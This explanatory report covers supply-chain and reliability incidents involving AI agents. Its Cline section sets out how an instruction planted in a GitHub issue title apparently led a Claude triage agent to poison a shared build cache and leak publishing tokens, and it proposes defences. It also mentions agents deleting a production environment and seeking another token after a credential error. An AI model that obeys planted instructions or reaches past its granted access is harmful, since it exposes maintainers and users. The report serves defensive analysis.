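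The value of *q* is also uncertain and probably differs between agents and people. Companies keep many failures quiet, and Halamish and Tokarev believe they see only a fraction of the total. But an agent's mistake is more newsworthy. If a person had deleted the same environment, a newspaper would hardly have covered, two months later, an outage of a cost-reporting tool in one Chinese region. Quinn harshly criticizes both of Amazon's replies but does not think the company's outages were unusually frequent or severe.

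### Peer review of production changes

After the December outage, AWS gave staff more training and made peer review mandatory for access to production, so a second engineer has to approve before the first can go ahead. Peer review is a normal response to an access error, although The Decoder finds it awkward for the user-error explanation that these safeguards came only after the incidents. AWS responded similarly in 2012, when it found that the developer's access had been left on permanently by mistake and began to require approval each time. It wrote then that this protection was already in use across its services and would have prevented the deletion. The rule added after the December outage may therefore have extended an existing requirement to access that had been exempt.

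How much the rule protects against an agent depends on what the reviewer sees. Amazon's wording, "peer review for production access", suggests that the reviewer approves the access. If the agent chooses its steps after that approval, the reviewer can't have checked them. To catch a decision to delete and recreate an environment, the reviewer needs to see the list of changes before they run. CloudFormation can produce such a list, including which resources it would replace.

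Reviewers can also make the same mistake. A colleague who relied on the same outdated wiki might well have approved the change behind the March incident. And review takes people's time, while agents produce changes quickly. Quinn objects that Amazon has been laying off the people who would do the reviewing. Roytburg puts the cuts at about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026.

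After the 2017 outage, AWS engineers changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity. These limits work without a reviewer and apply equally to a person's typing error and an agent's deliberate plan, but someone has to know in advance which limits to set.

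## The Cline release: from an issue title to developers' machines

The outdated wiki page at Amazon misled an agent by accident. At Cline, strangers could write text for an agent to read, and the agent could run commands.

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers use in their editor or from the command line. On 17 February 2026, somebody outside the project used a stolen Cline token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. For about eight hours, anyone who installed that version also got OpenClaw, an agent framework they hadn't asked for. The theft probably began with the title of an issue in Cline's public GitHub repository. An issue is a bug report or request that anyone with a free GitHub account can post.

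### A triage agent open to everyone

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an agent to sort new issues and give a first reply. Whenever someone opened an issue, GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running build pipelines, started a job that put the issue's title into a prompt for Anthropic's Claude. Claude could search the code, answer the author and run commands on the job's temporary machine. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) confirms that any GitHub user could trigger the job.

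This exposed the agent to prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions into text that an agent will read while working, as with the hidden instruction in Sotiropoulos's email example.

Security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw in late December and later described it in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). When he tested it on his own copy of the repository, Claude followed the planted instruction in every attempt. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) report in *GitInject* that leading models increasingly resist instructions in issues and proposed code changes. But an attacker can open many issues. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success.

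Cline concluded that its setup was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", the ability to run any command on the machine running the job.

### Why the parts looked contained

A stranger who took over the triage job would seem to gain little. The job ran on a machine that existed only for that run. Its GitHub token could write to issues and read the code, which was already public, but couldn't change the code. The only other secret in the job was the key for Cline's paid access to Claude. The publishing tokens belonged to other jobs, and Khan quotes an email from Cline telling him that production releases also needed a maintainer's approval.

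However, the triage job and the nightly release job shared a build cache, which keeps files such as downloaded packages so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again. On GitHub, jobs that ran on a repository's default branch, the main version of its code, shared one cache, and even a job that didn't need the cache could write to it. Cline's nightly job, which published a test version of the newest code, loaded packages from the cache and ran them. Anyone who could put a fake package in the cache could therefore run code in a job that had access to the publishing tokens.

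GitHub did not let a job overwrite an existing cache entry, which gave some protection. But in November 2025, a month before Cline added the agent, GitHub changed how soon it clears out old entries. Khan explains that this made tampering much easier, so the separation between Cline's jobs weakened without any change by Cline.

A token from the nightly job could also publish a production release on Visual Studio Code Marketplace, Open VSX and npm. The first two, which are stores for editor extensions, tie a token to a publisher, and Cline used the same publisher for its nightly and production extensions. On npm a token can be limited to one package, but the nightly and production versions of the command-line tool were in the same package. The maintainer's approval was required only to run the production job, so someone with a stolen token could publish without it.

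The path went from content (the title) to state (the cache) to authority (the tokens). A dependency map that listed only each job's credentials would have made the triage job look nearly harmless. An audit of the production job, which didn't load anything from the cache, might have given the same impression.

Tests that simulate an agent's surroundings can miss such connections too. Isbarov and colleagues ran 69 attack variants against agents in real GitHub jobs, and 14 succeeded. Of the three simulated test suites they compared with those results, InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14 and AgentDojo missed 10, because the simulated tools lacked files and settings found on the machines that run real jobs. The researchers chose some of the attacks to expose this gap, so the miss rates don't apply to attacks in general.

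### The unanswered report and the wrong token

The dates below come from Khan, from Cline, and from Bargury's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), which reconstructs the events largely from public archives of GitHub activity.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the triage agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately |
| 28 January | An unknown account opens an issue with an injected instruction in its title |
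| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in ways that suggest a tampered cache |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings; Cline removes the agent and begins replacing tokens |
| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that Cline's tokens still work |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked every old token |
| 17 February, 11:26 UTC | Version 2.3.0 appears on npm |
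| 17 February, 19:23 UTC | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0 |
| 17 February, 19:30 UTC | Cline marks 2.3.0 as deprecated, which warns people not to use it |

Cline did not reply to Khan's private report for 39 days, although he followed up three times. After he went public, Cline removed the agent within half an hour. It later told him that its response time had been unacceptable.

The publication of 2.3.0 was still avoidable at that point. While replacing the tokens, someone at Cline deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Cline had checked its organisation's token page on npm, which showed no active tokens but didn't list the exposed one. Khan forwarded the anonymous warning, which named npm and Open VSX. Cline answered that the replacement was complete, and six days later someone used the exposed npm token.

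The attacker probably didn't get the idea from the public disclosure, which came 12 days after the injected issue. Bargury suspects that the attacker found Khan's test copy, which was public at the time and contained similar instructions.

### About 4,000 downloads

Version 2.3.0 differed from the previous release only in its version number and one added line, which made npm install OpenClaw as well. The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as low. Bargury objects that an attacker who can publish a company's software has about the highest level of access there is. The low rating fits what happened to users, but the token allowed more serious attacks. The same line could have run any other command with the developer's own permissions.

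The usual figure of roughly 4,000 downloads comes from the security company StepSecurity. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) doesn't explain how the downloads were counted. The figure is plausible because Socket, another security company, put the package's normal traffic at around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours (report excerpted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, 2026).

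Some later accounts counted downloads as compromised machines. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) takes its headline from a blog post and describes 4,000 installations. As with LiteLLM, there are fewer victims than downloads, and some downloads come from security scanners that never install the package, so the number of developers' machines affected was probably well below 4,000. Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

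OpenClaw seems to have done little on those machines. Likhith warned that it sets up a permanent background service with access to the whole disk, but Plate (2026) found in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* that this installation neither set up nor started the service. Plate thought the attack looked more like a prank. A reader on LWN pointed out that OpenClaw also needs access to a language model before it can act.

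### How firmly the evidence ties the theft to the agent

Cline's post-mortem says an attacker "could" take the route through the triage agent, but doesn't state that the thief did. Khan called the agent "the most obvious path" to the tampered cache but wasn't certain the thief had used it.

The strongest evidence is the issue of 28 January, which Bargury recovered from an archive after someone deleted it. An account whose name imitated GitHub's own automation copied Cline's repository and, 12 minutes later, opened the issue. The title contained an instruction much like those in Khan's test copy. Within about five minutes the issue was retitled "user error" and closed. The suspicious failures in the nightly job began three days later and also affected the job that published to npm.

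The method and the timing fit, but no published log shows that Claude acted on that title or that the tokens leaked from the nightly job. Cline's email to Khan also mentions removing bots that reviewed proposed code changes, so the attacker may have got in another way. The person who stole the tokens may also not be the person who published the release.

Bargury attributes both acts to that account with high confidence, but a working copy of his report, preserved in *Claude Code transcript* (2026), lists as an open question whether a third party obtained the tokens and published 2.3.0. The published evidence does not settle this.

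The attacker very likely got in through the triage agent, but who published the release remains unknown. The Hacker News overstates the evidence when it says that the theft Khan had warned of "is exactly what happened". The AI Incident Database's "reportedly" fits the evidence better.

### Cutting the path

Khan recommended limiting the triage agent to reading files and performing a few operations on issues. Cline instead removed its AI triage and promised that any future automation would be read-only and unable to run commands. If the agent had been unable to run commands, it could not have tampered with the cache in the way Khan described.

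Removing such an agent's ability to run commands doesn't make it safe in every job, though. Microsoft researchers found that Claude's GitHub component could expose a job's secrets through its file-reading tool alone. Anthropic fixed this in May 2026. The model's answer can also do harm if a later step uses it without checking it. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes an official GitHub template in which a model only had to summarise an issue, but the next step inserted the summary into a command. An example workflow from Google had a similar weakness.

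Microsoft recommends that no agent job combine untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to make changes or communicate externally. The rule is sound, but applying it at Cline would have required someone to recognise the cache as a sensitive system. Another option is to have a maintainer approve each run. Isbarov and colleagues note that refusing approval blocks both the attack and the service, while granting it restores the exposure. Approval helps especially little with triage, because a maintainer who has to read every issue first has already done part of the agent's work.

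Cline also stopped using caches in every job that handles publishing credentials. This adds a few minutes to each build, but an attacker who controls the triage job can no longer use the cache to reach those credentials. In June 2026 GitHub made a related change for all its customers, announced in *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026). Jobs that outsiders can trigger still have read access to the default branch's cache but can no longer write to it.

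GitHub bases its rule on who can start a job, regardless of what the job reads. Scheduled jobs keep write access because outsiders can't start them, but the scheduled job in Google's example read issues written by outsiders. A project that runs an agent in such a job still needs to keep its release jobs from using the cache.

Separate credentials would have limited the damage from a theft. Khan advised publishing nightly versions under a different package name and publisher, with tokens that work only there. A thief could then have reached the people who test nightly builds, but not all Cline users. Giving the stored tokens different names would not be enough, because the registry controls what each token can publish.

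Cline's post-mortem doesn't list this separation among its changes. Cline instead relies on trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a release from an approved GitHub job that proves its identity with a short-lived token. Plate points out that Cline had already set this up before the attack but still allowed publishing with the older, long-lived token. Cline has since disabled that option, so there is no long-lived npm token left to steal. Code running inside an approved job could presumably still publish during the run, which is another reason to keep shared caches out of that job.

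Revoking the stolen token and confirming that it no longer worked would have prevented the release of 2.3.0. The most direct check is to try the old token and see whether the registry rejects it. Cline now tests the credential itself instead of relying on a dashboard. This is probably the easiest remedy, and it works even if nobody knows how the token leaked.

StepSecurity's monitoring flagged 2.3.0 14 minutes after publication, partly because the release lacked the signed record of origin that earlier ones had carried. Likhith recommends that users wait two days before adopting a new package version, a check his company sells. A two-day wait would have covered the whole eight hours, but it delays urgent security fixes unless a team makes exceptions for them.

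## Drift and Context.ai: when an AI product's access tokens are stolen

The Cline thief used one token to publish to everyone who installed a single package. A company that sells an AI agent may hold a token for every customer, because the agent needs one to work in that customer's systems. In August 2025, intruders used tokens stolen from Drift, a sales chat agent owned by Salesloft, to copy data from hundreds of companies. In April 2026, the hosting company Vercel disclosed a break-in that began at Context.ai, a small company with an AI agent platform.

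People carried out both attacks, and no published account suggests that an agent chose any of the steps. A better-behaved model would therefore have made no difference. But the attackers used connections that customers had set up for AI products, and an agent's mistakes could spread through the same connections.

### How an AI product gets standing access

According to Agarwal's *What the Vercel Context AI incident means for you*, Google issues two tokens when a user connects an agent to a Google account, and the agent's vendor stores both on its own servers. The access token typically works for about an hour. The refresh token lets the vendor get new access tokens without asking the user again, so the agent can keep working while the user is away.

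A refresh token can last for years. Aaron Parecki, a longtime contributor to the OAuth standard, calls this "an artifact of optimizing for user experience" in Security Point Break's *The App You Forgot About Is Still Reading Your Email* (2026). Few people would put up with a calendar assistant that asked for permission again every two days because its token had expired.

Requests made with a stolen token look much like the vendor's own. The user has already logged in and consented, so the platform doesn't ask for a password or a second factor. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) describes attackers who copied customer records in bulk without setting off the usual sign-in warnings. Microsoft says their activity often looked the same as legitimate use of Salesforce because they worked through applications that customers had approved.

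In the graph of possible effects, a vendor's token store has an arrow to every connected account. If the token from customer *k* reaches the set of systems *R*ₖ, a thief who copies the whole store can reach

*R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ∪ … ∪ *R*ₙ

for all *n* customers. Each customer approves only its own part of this and has no way to see how attractive the whole store is to a thief.

### From Salesloft's code to its customers' records

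Companies put Drift on their websites to talk to visitors, and most connected it to Salesforce. Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, to investigate the theft, and published the findings in its *Trust Center*. Intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then got into Drift's AWS environment and took its customers' OAuth tokens.

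Salesloft did not explain how the intruders entered the GitHub account or moved from there to AWS, as CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* pointed out in September. The later summary of Mandiant's work says that they searched for secrets and took environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it runs and often include passwords and keys. An AWS key among them would explain the move to AWS, but Salesloft hasn't confirmed that.

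From 8 to 18 August, the thieves used the tokens to export data from Salesforce. They then searched it for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). Larsen, an analyst at Google, later put the number of victims at 700 or more (The Record, *Salesloft*).

One of them was Cloudflare, three months before its own outage. Cloudflare (2025) reconstructed what the thieves did in its Salesforce account:

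| Time (UTC) | What the thieves did |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | Logged in and listed the types of record |
| 13 August, 19:33 | Looked up how support cases are structured and ran a broad query on them |
| 14 August | Counted accounts, contacts and users, and looked up the API's usage limits |
| 16 August, 19:28 | Counted the support cases |
| 17 August, 11:11 | Started a bulk export of the cases from a new network address |
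| 17 August, 11:15 | Deleted the record of the export job |

The thieves spent more than four days preparing, but the export took just over three minutes, too little time for a person to notice and respond. A chat agent has little reason to look up how many requests it can make, so an alert on unusual requests might have caught the thieves before they took most of the data.

### Keys in support tickets

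The stolen cases contained whatever customers had written to Cloudflare's support staff. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers for credentials, but some paste them into support tickets. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

A Cloudflare customer who pasted a token into a support ticket might never have heard of Drift. Cloudflare kept the ticket in Salesforce, and the thieves took it through Drift's connection. They could then have tried the token on the customer's Cloudflare account. The customer's own dependency map would probably have listed Cloudflare but not Salesforce or Drift.

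Stolen keys may also have led to another large breach. In November 2025, Salesforce detected unusual activity through applications made by Gainsight, a customer-management company that had been a victim of the Drift theft. Google knew of more than 200 Salesforce instances that might be affected, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers hit by yet another third-party vendor breach*. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* reports that a member of the criminal group ShinyHunters claimed to have entered Gainsight with secrets stolen through Drift. The claim fits what the thieves were searching for in August, though criminals have reasons to exaggerate.

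### Customers cut off by the remedy

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active token that connected Drift to Salesforce. Administrators had to reconnect the two products even if no one had stolen their data. Salesloft disclosed a security issue that day but didn't say that anyone had taken tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Cloudflare had no indication that the issue affected its own data until Salesforce and Salesloft contacted it on 23 August.

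Salesloft also wrongly told customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce that the problem did not affect them. On 28 August, Google confirmed that on 9 August someone had used tokens from Drift's email product to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then switched off Drift's connection to Workspace. Salesforce switched off Drift's connections to its own platform, the chat service Slack and the marketing product Pardot.

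By the end of August, Salesforce had also disconnected Salesloft's main sales platform, a separate product from Drift. Mandiant later found no evidence of anything beyond limited reconnaissance in that platform. Customers could still make calls and send emails, but records stopped passing between Salesloft and Salesforce. Automations that waited for a change in Salesforce didn't run, and sales forecasts were unavailable or out of date.

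Salesloft told customers that its AI agents were "not impacted" because they could use the data from the last synchronisation. This understated the effect, because the agents would miss any later updates in Salesforce, such as a salesperson's note that a client had asked for no more emails.

The connection came back on 7 September, but each customer had to reconcile the two sets of records before synchronisation resumed. PocketOS had a worse version of this problem when its restored database no longer matched Stripe's records. Drift was offline from 5 to 16 September, so its chat disappeared from customers' websites, and some of its integrations took longer to return.

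It's hard to fault Salesforce for disconnecting so much. Mandiant didn't confirm that Drift and the sales platform were separate until 6 September, and leaving a compromised connection open could have harmed customers far more than a week without synchronisation did. A company that relies on an agent's connections should still expect to lose them without warning, even when its own data is safe.

Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens itself by changing the keys that identified Drift to other services. But customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to cancel each key at the service that issued it.

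### One employee's consent at Vercel

Context.ai released its AI Office Suite in June 2025. The suite's agents made documents and presentations, and users could let them act in other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but its Google settings apparently let an employee give an outside product this access.

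According to Trend Micro, the attack started in about February 2026, when password-stealing malware infected Context.ai. In March, Context.ai discovered an intruder in its AWS environment. It hired investigators, informed one customer it knew was affected and shut the environment down. It did not conclude until April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens too. Shutting down the environment could not invalidate any stolen tokens, because someone had to revoke them at Google.

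According to Vercel's security bulletin (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into Vercel's internal systems. The bulletin doesn't explain how the attacker turned access through Context.ai into control of the Google account, or how they got from the Google account into the Vercel one. They could have done the latter with a login link sent to the employee's inbox.

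Inside Vercel, the attacker read environment variables belonging to a limited number of customers. Vercel calls these variables "non-sensitive", meaning that customers had not marked them as sensitive, a setting that prevents anyone from reading a variable's value later. The unmarked variables could still include API keys and database passwords. Vercel told the affected customers to replace them and warned that deleting a Vercel project would not be enough, since a stolen key would still give access to the system it belonged to.

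Vercel later found a few more compromised accounts. With help from GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket, it confirmed that nobody had tampered with the packages it publishes. It closed the incident on 16 October 2026.

The victims of the Drift theft had chosen Drift as a supplier, and some had vetted it. Zscaler, a security company that lost customer data, had sent Salesloft a security questionnaire, which Salesloft passed. Vercel, by contrast, had never bought anything from Context.ai, so even a careful review of Vercel's suppliers would have missed it.

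### How many connections companies know about

Most of the 2026 evidence on OAuth grants comes from companies that sell products to manage them. The most useful figures are measurements from Material Security's *The Access You Forgot You Granted* (2026), which examined 21 of the company's customers' Google Workspace environments. It found 22,332 different connected applications, an average of at least 1,063 per environment, since some may have appeared in several. Nobody had used 47% of them in the past 90 days, but they kept their permissions. About a quarter held permissions that Google classes as restricted, such as full access to Gmail or Drive.

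The report also says that more than a thousand applications hold live tokens "for users who are no longer there", but its explanation of that phrase includes people who changed jobs within the company or stopped using the tool. The number of tokens that belong to former employees is therefore unknown.

Survey results are less consistent. According to Security Point Break, 45% of security leaders in a Material Security survey said they did nothing to monitor grants at scale. In another survey, by the security vendor Vorlon, 89.2% of 500 American security chiefs claimed strong control of OAuth, but 27.4% reported a breach through stolen tokens or API keys in 2025. Security Boulevard's *Vorlon Survey* (2026) treats this as a gap between confidence and results. That may be right, but a company with strong controls can still be breached through a vendor, as Drift's customers were.

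None of these figures gives the share of its grants that a company knows about. To measure it, a company would have to write down the connections it believes it has and compare them with the lists its platforms hold:

share known = grants on both lists ÷ grants on the platforms' lists

Parecki says that when an employee connects an AI tool directly to another online service, the company's administrators can't see that connection unless the service shows it to them. He is working on a way for services to issue tokens only with the approval of the company's own login system. The company could then see and cancel all these connections in one place.

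An inventory helps most when someone acts on it. Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's application so that other administrators could search for it, which takes minutes with a complete list. But Zscaler already knew about its Drift token and had left it active. According to CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, the company stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons but kept the token until the end of August to make sure that nothing still depended on it, and the thieves used it during those weeks.

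A customer's inventory also can't include credentials inside a vendor, which only the vendor can find and remove. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in June 2026 thieves stole OAuth tokens from Klue, a market-intelligence company, and used them to reach the Salesforce data of at least five security firms. According to *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026), Huntress, one of the five, said the thieves had entered Klue with an old credential for a prototype that Klue had abandoned without disabling the credential.

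### Making a stolen token less useful

Okta, which sells login software, also used Drift, and the thieves tried a stolen token on Okta's Salesforce account. The attempts failed because Okta accepted requests only from a list of approved network addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) calls this restriction the most important control in preventing a breach. It works well for agents and other server software because their requests come from a fairly fixed set of addresses, and Salesloft had a list of Drift's addresses.

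Zscaler's security chief drew the same lesson from his company's loss. Comparing the two companies provides good evidence because the attackers and the product were the same, though the firms may have differed in other ways. The main obstacle is the setup work. Okta's security chief told CyberScoop that setting up the lists can take days or weeks and needs help from every vendor, and many SaaS products don't offer the feature at all. The method would also fail against intruders who sent their requests from the vendor's own servers, which the Drift thieves might have been able to do because they had been inside Drift's AWS environment.

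Okta also recommends binding each token to a secret key held by the program that requested it, a method called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). A copied token is then useless without the key. But if the vendor keeps the key on the same server as the token, a thief who can read both can still use the token.

Narrower scopes would have reduced what the thieves could take. A chat agent that passes on visitors' questions hardly needs to export every past support case. In Google Workspace, the Drift Email tokens worked only for accounts that someone had connected to Drift, so the thieves could not reach anyone else's mail. The "Allow All" grant at Vercel was much broader. But platforms limit how narrow a grant can be. Material Security's chief executive notes that no scope covers only the last six months of email, so an assistant preparing for tomorrow's meeting gets access to years of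 messages.

Short token lifetimes offer only limited protection. After the theft, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for its integrations every week. The thieves had waited about four and a half days between their first login and the export. If weekly replacement had already been in place and the login had fallen at a random point in the cycle, the chance of a replacement before the export would have been roughly 65%. This assumes that the thieves could no longer copy new tokens from Drift. Thieves who knew about the deadline would have exported the data on the first night. Expiry is more useful against forgotten grants, such as one to a product that an employee tried once.

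Keeping secrets out of support records can stop a data theft from leading to a break-in somewhere else, though it doesn't protect the names and phone numbers in those records. Asking customers not to paste keys isn't enough, as Cloudflare's 104 tokens show. Cloudflare wrote scanning tools to find those tokens after the theft. A company could run similar tools whenever a ticket arrives, remove any key from the text and tell the customer to replace it. It could also scan its existing records before a theft with TruffleHog, the free scanner the thieves used.

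## GitHub under the load of coding agents

The effects of the Drift and Context.ai break-ins spread through stolen credentials, but effects can also spread through load. If enough agents use the same platform, their combined traffic can slow or break it for everyone who depends on it, even if each agent works correctly. GitHub hosts code for more than 180 million developers, and in 2026 it struggled to keep up with growth that it attributed mainly to coding agents.

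### How fast the traffic grew

In October 2025, GitHub began a plan to increase its capacity tenfold, but by February 2026 it had decided to design for 30 times its current scale (GitHub, 2026). Its chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, wrote in April that the main reason was a sharp rise in work by agents since late December. Monthly activity had peaked at 90 million merged pull requests (proposals to merge code changes into a project), 1.4 billion commits (saved sets of code changes) and 20 million new repositories.

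GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) reports about 130 million merged pull requests and 2.9 billion commits a month. A year earlier, developers merged an average of 43.2 million pull requests a month, according to GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025).

Commit figures are harder to compare across years. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* reports 7.4 billion commits in October 2026, six times as many as a year before. That implies about 1.2 billion in October 2025, but GitHub's 2025 report gave a record of nearly 100 million for August 2025. The two figures can't be measuring the same thing, so merged pull requests are safer to compare.

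The most direct measure of agents' activity is the number of pull requests that started with an agent's draft. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's* (2026), there were 110 million in September 2026, roughly six times as many as in March, and their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40%. These figures imply a total of about 108 million pull requests in March and at most 275 million in September. Agents account for more than half of that growth, but pull requests started by people may have grown a lot too. Agents' share of all traffic is unknown, because an agent can send many API requests without opening a pull request.

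### What one pull request sets off

A pull request that fixes a typo can create work in a dozen parts of GitHub. GitHub stores the commits and checks whether they can merge and whether the project's branch protection rules allow it. It runs the project's tests on GitHub Actions, the service that also ran Cline's triage agent. It also updates search and sends notifications and webhooks. Fedorov also lists permissions, APIs, background jobs, caches and databases, which much of the other work relies on.

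When one of these parts is nearly full, a little more traffic can slow it down a lot. In the simplest model of a queue, with one server and requests that arrive at random, the average time to complete a request is

*T* = *S* ÷ (1 − *u*)

where *S* is the time the work itself takes and *u* is the share of time the server is busy. A request takes twice as long as the work at 50% use, 10 times as long at 90% and 100 times as long at 99%. In August, GitHub moved a third of Actions jobs off a crowded cluster, which cut the peak processor use of its cache from 98% to 80%. In this model, that would make requests ten times faster, though a real cache won't follow the formula exactly.

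The load on the database also depends on caches, which store recent answers so that fewer requests reach it. If the share of requests a cache handles falls from 99% to 98%, the database gets twice as many. On 3 March, a bug made a large part of GitHub's cache expire at once, and about 40% of requests to github.com failed, according to daily.dev (2026).

When cache misses increase, the database slows down and requests wait longer in its queue. Some callers stop waiting and resend their requests, which lengthens the queue further. Search, notifications and merging can then all slow down because they share one database.

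### What GitHub did and did not blame on agents

GitHub's two best-known failures in April had other causes. On 23 April, its merge queue, which combines approved pull requests in order, began producing wrong results because of a change to GitHub's own software. If a group contained more than one pull request and the project used squash merging, which turns each pull request into a single commit, later merges undid earlier changes. The fault affected 658 repositories and 2,092 pull requests. No commits disappeared, but the main version of the code in those projects was wrong, and GitHub couldn't safely repair all of them automatically.

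On 27 April, GitHub's search failed because its load balancers were overloaded. At the peak, up to 65% of searches timed out or returned an error. Fedorov first blamed a likely botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In its fuller April report, GitHub (2026) attributed the failure to anonymous scraping that came from more than 600,000 internet addresses and was designed to avoid its rate limits. The scrapers may have wanted the data for AI, but GitHub didn't identify them.

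Fedorov blamed agents for the growth in traffic but not for either of these incidents. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* asks why AI load broke GitHub and not other vendors. GitHub was moving from its own data centres to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, at the same time, which may partly explain it. Azure carried 12% of GitHub's load in May and about 58% by August. Ordinary mistakes also caused some outages. According to GitHub (2026), Actions had an outage on 5 May, and the repair introduced a configuration fault that caused another the next day.

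The number of incidents hasn't followed traffic either. GitHub's monthly reports, including GitHub (2026), list ten incidents in April, nine in May, six in June, eight in July and five in August. *GitHub availability report* (Oleksy, 2026) lists two in September and eight in October. Agents started more pull requests in September than in any earlier month for which GitHub has given a figure. A 20-minute fault and a ten-hour outage each count as one incident, so these counts are weak evidence against an effect of load.

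The case for blaming load is stronger for the August outages. Fedorov called those on 6 and 17 August "capacity failures at their core" and said that growth explained the pressure on GitHub's systems but didn't excuse the outages. On 6 August, a routine deployment briefly took some servers out of use, and the rest didn't have enough spare capacity to cover for them. Agents made such failures more likely by using up spare capacity, even though no agent did anything wrong.

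### How one request becomes 81

Programs usually retry a request that fails, because many faults pass within seconds. But retries multiply when several layers of software each make their own. Suppose a gateway calls a service, the service calls a data store, and the data store calls a database, and each of the three callers tries up to three times. One request to the gateway can then produce

3 × 3 × 3 = 27

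requests to the database. If an agent also tries its request to the gateway three times, the total is 81.

These are the totals if every try fails, each layer uses all its tries before reporting a failure, and no layer stops early because the layer above has given up. The three tries include the first. With three retries after the first try at each layer, the totals would be 64 and 256.

If only some tries fail, the numbers are much lower. Suppose the fault is in the database alone and each try fails independently with probability *p*. The layers together keep trying until one try succeeds or they have used all *N*, so the expected number of database requests is

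1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*^(*N* − 1) = (1 − *p*^*N*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

| Share of tries that fail | Three layers (*N* = 27) | Three layers and an agent (*N* = 81) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 9.4 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 23.8 | 55.7 |
| 100% | 27 | 81 |

The agent's own retries hardly matter until almost every try is failing. But *p* rises during an overload because additional requests make more tries fail, so a system can move from the first row of the table to the last.

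In *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, Mehan and Saluja (2026) simulated a chain of five services that could each handle 1,000 requests a second and normally received 500. When 60% of requests failed at three of the services, retries raised the peak load by only 34%, although their formula allowed for a tenfold increase. They attribute the gap mainly to full queues rejecting requests. Retries still reduced the share of requests that succeeded from 55.4% to 41.5%. They say this happened because retries compete with new requests for places in the queue. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a peak of about 670 requests a second, well below capacity, so the size of the drop may depend on details of their simulator.

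The paper's survey of real code is more convincing. It covers 113 retry settings in 23 popular Python projects. Only one setting randomised its delay, and 31% retried with no delay. None of the projects coordinated retries between services. The sample is small, and three projects supplied 44% of the settings, but it contains no evidence that programmers plan for retries at other layers.

Agents add a kind of retry that ordinary software can't easily count. After a tool's automatic retries run out, the model reads the error and may send a slightly different request, which every layer below the model handles as new.

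A misleading error could make this worse. On 10 June, a faulty configuration caused about 9% of GitHub's API requests to fail with an error wrongly indicating that the caller wasn't authorised, according to GitHub (2026). Some connected applications responded by repeatedly logging in. An agent might look for another token, as the one at PocketOS did after a credential mismatch, so a fault in one channel could spread into another.

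### Overload that outlasts its cause

An overloaded system sometimes stays overloaded after the additional traffic goes away, because the overload causes enough retries to sustain itself. Researchers call this a metastable failure.

In an example from *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu et al., 2026), a server can answer 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Clients resend any request left unanswered for four steps. After a short surge, the server clears the queue with its spare capacity of five requests per step. But if the surge lasts long enough, the queue grows past 140 requests, more than the server can answer in four steps. Each new request then produces at least one retry, so at least 60 requests arrive per step even after the surge ends. The server keeps working at full speed but spends much of its time on requests it has already answered.

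In a similar simulation in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), the queue was still full 600 seconds after the load dropped. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) summarises an earlier study of 22 real metastable failures at 11 organisations, in which retries sustained more than half of them.

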